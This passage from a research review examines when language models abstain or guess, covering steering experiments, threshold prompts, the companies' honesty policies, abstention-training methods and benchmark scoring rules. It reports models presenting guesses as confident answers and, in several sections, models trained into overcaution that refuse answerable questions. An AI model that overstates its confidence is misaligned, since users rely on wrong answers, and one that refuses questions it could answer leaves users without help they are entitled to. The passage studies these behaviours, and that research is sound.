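Phase 3 steered Gemma's hidden states to test whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored its answer only weakly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy. They then added or subtracted the average difference in hidden states between the groups while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

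Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and Gemma got 59% of its answers right. The strongest push toward high confidence lowered abstention to 7%, and Gemma got 54% right. About half of the roughly 60 extra answers per 100 questions were therefore correct. Steering changed how many questions Gemma answered far more than it improved its choice of which ones to answer.

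The experiment shows that an internal state in Gemma controls abstention, but it is less certain that this state is confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how far Gemma favored answering over abstaining, so the steering may have acted directly on the tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. But a model abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain.

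A later experiment partly avoids this circularity. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, steered Gemma 4 with a pattern linked to its verbal confidence ratings. The pattern came from hidden states recorded before the prompt mentioned abstaining, but steering with it still changed how often the model later abstained.

### Following a stated threshold

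In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues stated the confidence threshold in the prompt, varying it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They instructed the models to estimate their confidence silently, answer only if it was above the threshold, and otherwise choose "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. Asking for advice may be more attractive than admitting ignorance, so the abstention rates aren't comparable with those in Phase 2.

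Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models, unlike in the small open models Moon tested. Phase 1 confidence still helped predict which questions the four models would skip, and for GPT-4o its effect was about as large as the threshold's. So the models were combining the instruction with some information about the particular question.

The models did not combine their confidence with the threshold as instructed. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but according to the fitted curve, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. It also shifted only gradually from answering to abstaining as the threshold rose. At 80% confidence, the curve implies that GPT-4o would abstain on about 18% of questions with a threshold of zero and still answer about 15% with a threshold of 100%.

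DeepSeek answered too readily on questions of average difficulty. According to Kumaran and colleagues' equation, when its confidence was 80%, it switched from answering to abstaining at a threshold of around 96%. They describe DeepSeek as essentially well calibrated because they calculated a switching point of about 76%, but that calculation sets the difficulty score to zero, the value for the hardest questions.

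Higher thresholds also improved accuracy only slightly. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were correct rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each ten-point increase in the threshold. It got 64% right when it had to answer every question, so this trend would put its accuracy somewhere in the 70s at a threshold of 90%.

### How much depends on the prompt

The Phase 2 prompt did much more than permit abstention. It urged the models to be very careful, included the line "It's better to be safe than sorry", and warned that some questions might have no correct choice. In fact, every question had one. The false warning gave the models a reason to reject even a correct choice, which may be why so many right answers disappeared.

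Given the same prompt, the four models in the analysis abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%, and the researchers left it out. Forty abstentions are too few to fit a reliable curve, but leaving Llama out means that the findings cover only models that used the option often. Llama may have had equally informative confidence without acting on it, and that kind of case matters most for the idea that models wait for permission.

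The wording of the instruction also mattered in Phase 4. Gemma had barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers used whichever of their 20 paraphrases made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. With that paraphrase, it abstained on every question, as it should have, since no model can be more than 100% confident. With several of the others, it abstained on 80% of questions or fewer.

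Choosing the most effective paraphrase is a fair way to test whether confidence can influence Gemma's abstention, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with wording an ordinary user might choose. Together, the phases suggest that confidence affects which questions a model skips, while the wording and the model's training largely determine how many it skips.

Two other results support this division. When Kumaran's follow-up removed the cautionary sentence from one of its prompts, the models abstained less, but still more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right answer from multiple-choice questions and told 11 models that they could choose none of the options. The models still picked an option at rates ranging from 12% to 97.5%. Each model's rate fell between its rates in two other formats, one with an explicit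 "none" option and one in which several questions shared a pool of answers.

### A plain sentence of permission

A small independent project, *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, used a milder prompt, closer to what a user might write. It asked nine open models 247 obscure questions based on random Wikipedia pages. One system prompt specified only the answer format, and the other also allowed the model to leave the answer blank if it didn't know. Another model classified each reply as correct, incorrect or an expression of doubt.

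With permission, 17.4% of the previously wrong answers turned into doubt, compared with 9.5% of the right ones, a difference of 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.8). So the effect was selective, but more than four-fifths of the wrong answers didn't turn into doubt.

Suppose a model gets 30 out of 100 obscure questions right and 70 wrong. At these rates, permission to abstain would remove about 12 wrong answers and 3 right ones, leaving 58 wrong and 27 right. The share of its answers that are right would rise only from 30% to about 32%.

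The models also varied widely around the average. Llama 405B and Qwen 72B, which were the most accurate without permission to abstain, were the most selective with it. The GPT-oss models showed no clear sign of selectivity, and the DeepSeek reasoning models were closer to them than to Llama. If permission simply let models use self-knowledge they all had, the effect shouldn't vary so much.

### Standing by an answer and being right

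Kumaran's follow-up separates answering from abstaining more cleanly. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". Four of the eight models reasoned before answering, and the hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam.

Every model abstained more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, on every set of questions. The difference ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points for non-reasoning models and from 5 to 26 for reasoning models. These results extend the earlier finding to reasoning models and again show that abstention tracks correctness only loosely.

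The confidence ratings predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The ratings could still be good estimates of correctness. A model that rates ten answers at 60% and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, the same ratings predict its decisions perfectly.

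Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the model's answer probabilities could explain. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a typical AUROC of 0.64. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing. The ratings therefore partly reflected a tendency to answer rather than abstain that had little to do with whether the answer was right.

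Probes of Gemma 4's hidden states showed the same pattern. Like the probes for answerability, they read information that the model hadn't expressed. Just after Gemma answered, and before it had the option to abstain, the probes predicted its later decision about whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Permission may therefore bring out a disposition that already exists but doesn't accurately reflect what the model knows.

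Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested self-knowledge without the language of abstention. Models played a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate to maximize the team's correct answers. Because passing was a strategic choice, a model couldn't do well just by producing a familiar phrase of caution.

Ackerman measured how closely each decision matched whether the model had got the question right earlier, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the best result was 0.3. Some models' answer probabilities predicted their decisions better, at almost 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than both the model and the teammate playing alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

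The models often relied on visible signs of difficulty instead, and sometimes misread them. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. In Phase 2, such features hardly mattered. The two studies measured these features differently. Ackerman also asked some models how many college-educated people would know each answer, which may capture apparent difficulty better than a statistical summary of the wording.

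Some models seldom passed on a question even when the teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models showed a bias toward answering in nearly every test, which Ackerman attributes to training. So a model can have useful information about its chances of answering correctly and still use it poorly. Ackerman tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better.

### Telling a flawed question from a gap in knowledge

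A model with real self-knowledge should also be able to identify why it can't answer, so that it can ask the user for a missing detail or look up a fact it doesn't know. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* tested this by allowing 18 models three responses: an answer, a label for questions that nobody could answer as written, and a label for answerable questions that the model couldn't answer confidently.

The test contains more than 3,500 questions. Some are unanswerable, and the rest are hard, usually requiring a web search or advanced mathematics. The researchers scored each label with F1, which is high only when a model applies the label to most of the cases that fit it and few that don't. The table shows the scores on questions that mainly require knowledge.

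| Model | Recognizing a flawed question | Recognizing its own limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 70% | 4% |

All four models were better at recognizing flawed questions than their own limits, which two of them rarely recognized. On the reasoning questions, the standard version of Qwen3 235B scored 85% at recognizing its limits, while the version trained to reason at length scored zero, even though their accuracy was almost the same. The researchers suspect that training to solve problems teaches a model to treat every problem as solvable, and so to label the question flawed when it fails to find a solution.

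Models confused questions that have no answer with questions whose answer they didn't know. In one problem, Marissa makes three-quarters as many pounds of chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and the task is to find how much they make together in a 12-hour day. The problem can't be solved because it doesn't include how much either of them makes. Models often introduced algebraic symbols for the missing amounts and then reported that they were unable to solve it. Another question was which phrase an editor removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. This has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable.

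These models were right to abstain but gave the wrong reason. On one set of questions, two models abstained about as often when "I don't know" was the only way to abstain as when they had to choose between the two labels. Deciding to abstain therefore seems to require less self-knowledge than explaining why.

The scores for recognizing limits should be interpreted with some caution because the test counts an abstention on an answerable question as a success even if the model could have answered it. GPT-4o mini got 16% of the knowledge questions right and GPT-4o only 10%, probably because GPT-4o abstained more. Some of the larger model's apparent self-knowledge may therefore be a general tendency to abstain.

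### How close models come to calibrated abstention

Abstaining often, as Ling and colleagues' models did on answerable logic questions, doesn't show that a model is calibrated. A convincing test would first require the model to answer every question several times, to estimate its chance of being right on each. When it is then allowed to abstain, it should rarely skip questions it gets right nine times out of ten, and usually skip those it gets right one time in ten. If the prompt states a confidence threshold, the answers the model still gives should be right at least that often.

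The four-phase experiment shows the first pattern only weakly and the second not at all. Newer models may come closer to showing both. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* gave eight newer models 194 questions about findings from individual papers on the Arctic, always with an option to abstain. The table shows four of them. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the share of answers that were right when the right answer was among the options.

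| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% | About 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% | About 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% | About 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2% | About 58% |

The researchers count every abstention in the first column as a mistake, but some may have been sensible. Per 100 questions, Astra gave about 34 right answers and 3 wrong ones, while Sol gave about 57 right and 42 wrong. If Astra would have done about as well as Sol when forced to answer, abstaining lost it about 23 right answers and prevented about 39 wrong ones. Its abstentions would then be far more selective than GPT-4o's were in Phase 2.

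In the second column, where the right answers were missing, Astra still chose a wrong answer 26% of the time. If it had remembered the findings behind its 34 right answers, it should have noticed their absence and abstained on nearly all of the questions. Some of its right answers therefore probably came from choosing the most plausible option. Some may also have been easy to spot, because language models wrote the questions and the wrong choices, and no Arctic expert checked them. Requiring Astra to answer the questions it skipped would show how many it could have got right, but the researchers didn't include such a test.

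## Whether training can make models abstain unprompted

The Arctic study offered an option to abstain on every question, but chatbot users rarely offer one. If models abstain only when invited, most users won't benefit. Developers could try training models to abstain uninvited, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents suggesting that they want this.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

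In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to express uncertainty by default, without being asked, when a question exceeds their knowledge, reasoning ability or available information. As a rule of thumb, they should do so whenever the uncertainty would, or should, affect what the user does.

However, "Express uncertainty" is a weak default because it is a guideline, which context alone can override. The rule against lying is stronger, because only an explicit instruction can override it, and it also requires the model to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. These rules can conflict, for example when a user asks for someone's birthday in the form DD-MM and nothing else. The model could take the format as a reason to leave out any caveat, but a made-up date without a warning would mislead the user, which the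 rule against lying forbids.

The Spec also ranks possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In one of its examples, a model that can't recall the MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a code computed from the word) should say it isn't sure and suggest a tool. Offering a wrong hash with "I believe" is a violation. In another example, a competition math problem, admitting failure after several attempts is only a minor fault, but replying "This question is too hard for me" is a violation.

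OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with guidelines still serving as weak defaults. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

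Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude models should think and behave, tells Claude never to create false impressions, even through framing or selective emphasis. A guess stated as fact gives a false impression of how much the model knows, so this rule applies whether or not the user has asked for candor. The constitution also tells Claude not to act in a way that contradicts its completed reasoning. s1.1's answer to the ladder problem would break that rule, because it didn't mention the missing length that the model had noted in its reasoning.

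Both companies therefore treat honesty about uncertainty as a default, but neither wants models to abstain too readily. Anthropic says that Claude should never see an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and it considers deliberately vague answers dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people. Training has to discourage guessing without teaching the model to avoid hard questions.

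### Early training with "I don't know" labels

R-Tuning and *Alignment for Honesty*, both from 2024, taught models to abstain by example. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach. Researchers ask a model the training questions, label the ones it answers incorrectly "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result.

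The labels describe what the model knew when the researchers tested it. If later training teaches it some of those 4,000 answers, their labels will be wrong, and the model will have learned to deny knowing things it knows. Checking every question beforehand is also expensive.

Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it scores the replies the model gives during training. TruthRL, a 2026 method that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

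### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tested whether instructions alone could make models cautious. They told 11 leading models that they could abstain, that an error would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and that they should maximize their expected score. The questions covered school math, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answered every question and got 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstained would score zero.

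Kalai and colleagues' models did abstain more on SimpleQA as the stated penalty rose. The type of question may explain the difference. It may be easier for a model to detect that it can't recall an obscure fact than to detect that its solution to a math problem is wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error scores −λ. As with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, each λ implies a confidence target, which is 50% when λ is 1, 83% when it is 5 and 91% when it is 10.

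In the main experiment, the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for each of six penalties. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A third of the puzzles were hard.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues say that errors fell below 2% at these penalties, although their other figures for the penalty of 1 allow an error rate of up to about 3%. With a penalty of 10, errors fell below 1%, and with a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

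Abstaining on everything was a failure of training, since a better policy was available. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers rescored it with a penalty of 20, while a model that always abstains scores zero. The likely cause is the training method, which compares several replies to the same puzzle and reinforces those with above-average scores. If most early answers are wrong, abstaining scores best. Once every reply is an abstention, none scores above average, so none is reinforced and the model stops learning. The model trained with a penalty of 10 came close to this, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but by step 300 the rate had fallen to 10%.

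The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition-style math problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 89% | 11.4% | Almost 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | About 93% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

With a penalty of 1, the model avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer it lost. With a penalty of 10, it lost about 26 right answers per 100 problems and avoided about 9 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least roughly three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on medical questions, including a set they had not used in training.

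The models sometimes abstained on problems they could solve. When the researchers let the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 try again after abstaining, for up to 64 attempts in total, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so nearly four-fifths of the abstentions replaced by answers became right answers. In many cases, the model seems to have abstained only because it hadn't found a solution on that attempt.

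These results don't show that training can make models abstain unprompted. Mohamadi and colleagues added an instruction permitting abstention to every training problem. Their models may have learned to weigh the risk of an error only when that instruction is present, and might go back to guessing without it. The same may be true of the models in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, where every prompt included the value of an abstention.

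One further experiment gives some reason to expect trained abstention to carry over to prompts that don't give permission to abstain. The researchers trained a single model with penalties that varied from problem to problem, and stated each penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points between the models trained separately. Training had created a tendency to abstain that depended only weakly on the stated penalty. However, removing permission to abstain changes the prompt more than changing the penalty does.

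Methods that train models to report their confidence have a similar limitation. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer a question, reflect on the answer and then estimate how likely it is to be right. Because the procedure asks for the estimate, an accurate estimate doesn't show that the model would express uncertainty unprompted.

### Leaving the decision to a separate program

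Zhang and colleagues question whether a model needs to learn to abstain. In October 2026 they proposed TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). TAPS trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so the model gains nothing by saying "I don't know". A separate program then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds those below a threshold. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

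Comparing TAPS with abstention training is harder than it looks. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors, but the second might do just as well if it gave only its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold until both methods answer the same share of questions, *c*. They then break down the error rate among those answers, *r*:

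*r* = *r*₀ / *c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. *A* is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the answers given. *D* is the share of the withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong, and a method then makes it abstain on 25. If it would have gotten 20 of those 25 wrong, *D* is 80%. That leaves 20 errors among 75 answers, an error rate of 27%. If training also corrects six of those errors, the rate falls to 19%, even though the model is no better at knowing when to abstain.

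Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a separate program that sampled several answers from the original model and checked whether they agreed in meaning. TruthRL's training had therefore not made the model better than this program at choosing when to abstain. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because its training had also improved the answers.

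When TAPS estimated confidence with a probe of the model's hidden states, its error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The advantage over TruthRL was inconsistent, as TAPS beat it in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But TAPS was much easier to adjust, since retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed how often it answered.

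TAPS doesn't depend on permission in the prompt, because the program decides whether to abstain after the model has answered. This may be the most practical solution for someone running a factual question service. But the model still guesses, and anyone who uses it without the program will get those guesses. Training for accuracy also often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the probe afterward.

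The tests used factual questions with known answers, so they don't show whether TAPS would catch false premises or missing details. If a model assigns high confidence to a date for when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, TAPS might not withhold the date. Withholding an answer also doesn't tell the user what is wrong with the question, whereas a model that abstains well can point out that Orwell didn't write the book.

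### What survives when the permission is removed

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the effects of training carry over to prompts that don't mention abstaining. They trained open models in several ways and ran AbstentionBench on each one twice, once with an instruction about abstaining and once without. They treated the run without the instruction as the main test because it is closer to ordinary use.

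The table compares four kinds of training on two sizes of Qwen3. "Ordinary" training used about 9,500 sample solutions to math problems, followed by reinforcement learning for right answers. "More solutions" used about 80,000 samples. "Abstention" followed ordinary training with another stage of reinforcement learning, in which some questions lacked information or had false premises. "Comparison" is the researchers' own method. Each arrow goes from the result with the silent prompt to the result with the instruction. The false abstention rates are calculated from the published results.

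| Training | Correct abstention, 4B | False abstention, 4B | Correct abstention, 14B | False abstention, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% → 63% | 4% → 10% | 45% → 50% | 3% → 4% |
| More solutions | 54% → 64% | 6% → 9% | 50% → 61% | 4% → 7% |
| Abstention | 48% → 72% | 5% → 18% | 47% → 55% | 4% → 5% |
| Comparison | 50% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 52% → 63% | 4% → 7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that abstention training mostly produces "prompt-conditioned" abstention, because the 4B model with this training abstained correctly on 72% of unanswerable questions with the instruction and 48% without it, an elicitation gap of 24 points. But the 4B model with only ordinary training had a gap of 20 points, so most of the gap can't be a side effect of abstention training.

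Abstention training also helped under the silent prompt. Compared with ordinary training, it raised correct abstention by 11 points in a 3B Llama model and by 5, 3 and 2 points in the 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen models. With the instruction, the gains were 16, 9, 6 and 5 points, respectively. The gains under the silent prompt were therefore about two-fifths to two-thirds as large as those with the instruction.

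Training can make models abstain more without permission, but the effect here was small. With all four methods, models of every size abstained on at most 54% of the unanswerable questions under the silent prompt.

The researchers' own method doesn't reward abstaining. Before ordinary training, they trained the model to judge about 70,000 pairs of solutions to math problems, deciding which solution in each pair was more trustworthy, or whether both were good or both bad. The idea is that a model that can recognize bad reasoning in someone else's solution may also recognize it in its own. At 8B and 14B, the method had the best combined score for correct and false abstention under the silent prompt.

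That explanation is plausible but unproven. At 3B and 4B, the models trained on more sample solutions scored higher under the silent prompt, though they were never trained to judge solutions or abstain. Better general reasoning may therefore account for some of the improvement. Each model also answered each AbstentionBench question only once, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

A model that abstained more on one benchmark didn't always do so on another. Li and colleagues gave the 4B models questions with retrieved passages, some of which contradicted each other. The correct response was to abstain when the passages supported no clear answer. The model trained on more solutions, which had been the best 4B model on AbstentionBench under the silent prompt, was the worst here. It correctly abstained 18% of the time, compared with 32% after ordinary training, 35% after comparison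 training and 39% after abstention training. The original model did best, at 42%, but only because it abstained often, even when the passages contained an answer.

### The cost of abstaining too much

More intensive training can increase unprompted abstention. Li and colleagues trained another set of models on 80,000 examples, about 23,000 of which showed the model abstaining on a math problem that had no answer. These models had better combined abstention scores than the comparison-trained models, both with and without the instruction, so the abstention carried over to prompts that lacked the instruction.

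They also abstained on many questions they should have answered. Under the silent prompt, the 14B model got 76.7% of the answerable questions right, compared with 85.2% for the comparison-trained model. With the instruction, the figures fell to 68.1% and 84.0%. Permission therefore made an already overcautious model more cautious. If developers train models to abstain by default, adding "If you don't know, say so" to the prompt may start to do harm.

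AbstentionBench understates this loss of right answers because almost half of the questions Li and colleagues used from it call for abstention. If only 50 out of 1,000 questions from real users did, then at the rates for the silent prompt, the more cautious model would give about 81 fewer right answers to the other 950 than the comparison-trained model. The comparison-trained model would abstain on about 26 of the 50, so the cautious one could prevent at most about 24 more unjustified answers, though it might also avoid some errors among the 950. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

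The right level of caution also depends on the use. A separate program can apply a different threshold to each use, but a model with a fixed tendency to abstain can't easily suit them all.

### Whether a model that waits for permission is honest

Li and colleagues prefer to test models with a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining, because a model that abstains only when told to may be "merely following an abstention instruction". On this view, a model should be honest without a reminder. The practical case for this is strong, because people who don't know that chatbots guess are the least likely to ask for a warning and the most likely to believe a wrong answer.

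But some models do more than merely follow such an instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it selectively on the physics videos, so its failure when the prompt didn't mention abstaining came from not acting on information it had, rather than from lacking that information.

The other side can argue that a bare question is often a request for a best guess. An examiner who sets a multiple-choice test expects candidates to guess and doesn't treat a ticked answer as a claim of certainty. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that Claude is answering within the practice. By the same reasoning, a model that picks an option on an exam question isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. Much of the evidence that models guess comes from tests like this, so it probably makes them look more dishonest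 than they are.

The argument works only if the user shares the assumption. Someone who asks a chatbot for a researcher's birthday usually expects either the real date or an admission that the model doesn't know it. A guess can be honest if the model says it's a guess. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec recommends "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, and phrases such as "I think" when it has one that could well be wrong.

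Flagging a guess as uncertain also lowers the confidence needed to make it worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a confident error loses 3, so answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. If a hedge reduces the value of a right answer to 0.8 and the loss from a wrong one to 0.8, because the user knows to check it, the threshold falls to 50%. At a 60% chance of being right, a confident answer averages −0.6 points, abstaining scores zero, and a flagged guess averages 0.16. These values are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever a warning reduces the harm of an error by more than it reduces the value of a right answer. A model that flags its guesses can therefore be useful on questions where a model that can only answer confidently or abstain should abstain.

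Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) developed a training method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They add hedges to a model's own answers to reflect how much those answers vary when someone repeats the question, then fine-tune the model on the hedged answers. They aim to change how the model expresses its answers without changing the answers. A model that gave three different birthdays in three attempts would learn to sound unsure about all of them.

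This avoids the loss of right answers that comes with abstention training, but it can't catch consistent mistakes. A model that named Sydney as Australia's capital every time would show no variation, and so would have no reason to hedge. Some tasks also leave no room for a hedge, such as giving a computer program a date in a fixed format. A model that can't flag its guess there must either abstain or mislead the user.

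A model that is unsure can be honest without abstaining if it labels its answer as a guess, but most models don't do this reliably now. Eikema and colleagues report that even strong models typically give answers without hedges, or with hedges that don't match how much their answers vary. The video models that described collisions they couldn't see didn't present those descriptions as guesses. Even a user who wanted a best guess would have needed to know that it was one.

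## How evaluations should measure and report the gap

An evaluator who tests a model with only one prompt can make it look careless or careful, depending on the prompt. On the physics videos that Pramono and colleagues used, when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.126 on a combined measure of accuracy and selective abstention, slightly below the 0.142 scored by Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model. When the prompt told both models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.447 and Qwen 0.155. Both comparisons are correct, so someone choosing between the models needs to know which prompt is closer to their own.

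### What each prompt is good for

The best reason to score prompts that don't mention abstention is that most people ask questions that way. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. It subtracts four points for each error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%, but doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. The goal is to measure the "shipped" behavior that customers get rather than how well a system follows scoring instructions. OpenAI's *simple evals*, public code for running benchmarks, likewise uses simple instructions because OpenAI believes they better reflect realistic use.

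A prompt that doesn't mention abstention can still be unrealistic. Many chatbots can search the web, and *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models get nearly all of its 1,000 factual questions right when they can use such tools. Chatbot makers also add system prompts. An evaluator who wants to know what the public gets should therefore test the chatbot itself, with its usual tools and instructions.

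Scoring a model under the best permission prompt shows what it can do. This matters most to developers, who can put any instruction in a system prompt. A company building a legal research tool has little reason to reject a model for guessing under a prompt it will never use. But the best of 20 prompts will look better than it is, because some of its advantage on those questions is luck, so the evaluator should choose the wording on one set of questions and report the score on another.

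Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the prompt, because the harm from an error depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. Without a stated penalty for errors, it is unclear how cautious the model should be, and it may lose points for being more or less cautious than the evaluator intended. Stating the rule removes that ambiguity and lets evaluators test whether the model adjusts to the stakes. But few users state a penalty, and a model that abstains properly when the prompt includes the rule may still guess when it doesn't.

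The best general policy is to report results both with and without permission to abstain and to treat the gap as a finding, as survey researchers did in split-ballot experiments. If the gap is large on unanswerable questions and small on answerable ones, a developer can infer that a better prompt could prevent many errors. That inference requires results from both a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining and the best prompt that permits it.

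### The prompts and scoring rules in use

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K to the list of well-known benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. Tests of factual recall usually record abstentions, but they differ in whether the prompt allows them.

SimpleQA's prompt doesn't mention abstaining. Kalai and colleagues gave models the question alone, and EvalScope's *simple qa*, one public version of the test, only puts "Answer the question:" in front of it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They then calculate an F-score from the share of all questions the model got right and the share of its attempted answers that were right. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays closer to the lower one. If a model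 attempts a share *a* of the questions and gets a share *c* of all questions right, this simplifies to:

*F* = 2*c* / (1 + *a*)

This score still encourages a lot of guessing. A guess with a chance *p* of being right adds an average of 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score on average whenever *p* is greater than *F*/2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole of this kind, which they credit to Kalai, and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for errors instead.

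Haas and colleagues kept the three grades and the F-score for SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of SimpleQA questions, and clarified how to grade hedges. A reply that names two candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. A reply that gives an answer and adds "I'm not sure" is graded right or wrong as if it had expressed no doubt. The test therefore gives no credit for labeling an answer as a guess, even though the label could stop a user from relying on a wrong answer.

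The research group Epoch AI runs a separate version of *SimpleQA Verified* that now discourages abstention. Since August 27, 2026, its prompt has included the line "This is a guessing game, not a test" and a request for a single best guess. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. The Claude figures are clear counterexamples to the strong claim. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

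The prompt change is sensible because Epoch AI reports plain accuracy. Under the old prompt, a low score could reflect caution as well as ignorance, as Mondak argued about political knowledge tests. Luskin and Bullock's point about lucky guesses matters less here because the questions are open-ended. But the new scores don't measure whether a model would admit ignorance when it hasn't been asked to guess.

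*AA-Omniscience* prompts models to give "JUST the answer (no explanation)" and permits them to abstain, but doesn't tell them how much better abstaining is than a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model following this prompt might reasonably require more confidence before answering, and lose points as a result.

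| Test | Does the prompt mention abstaining? | Main score |
|---|---|---|
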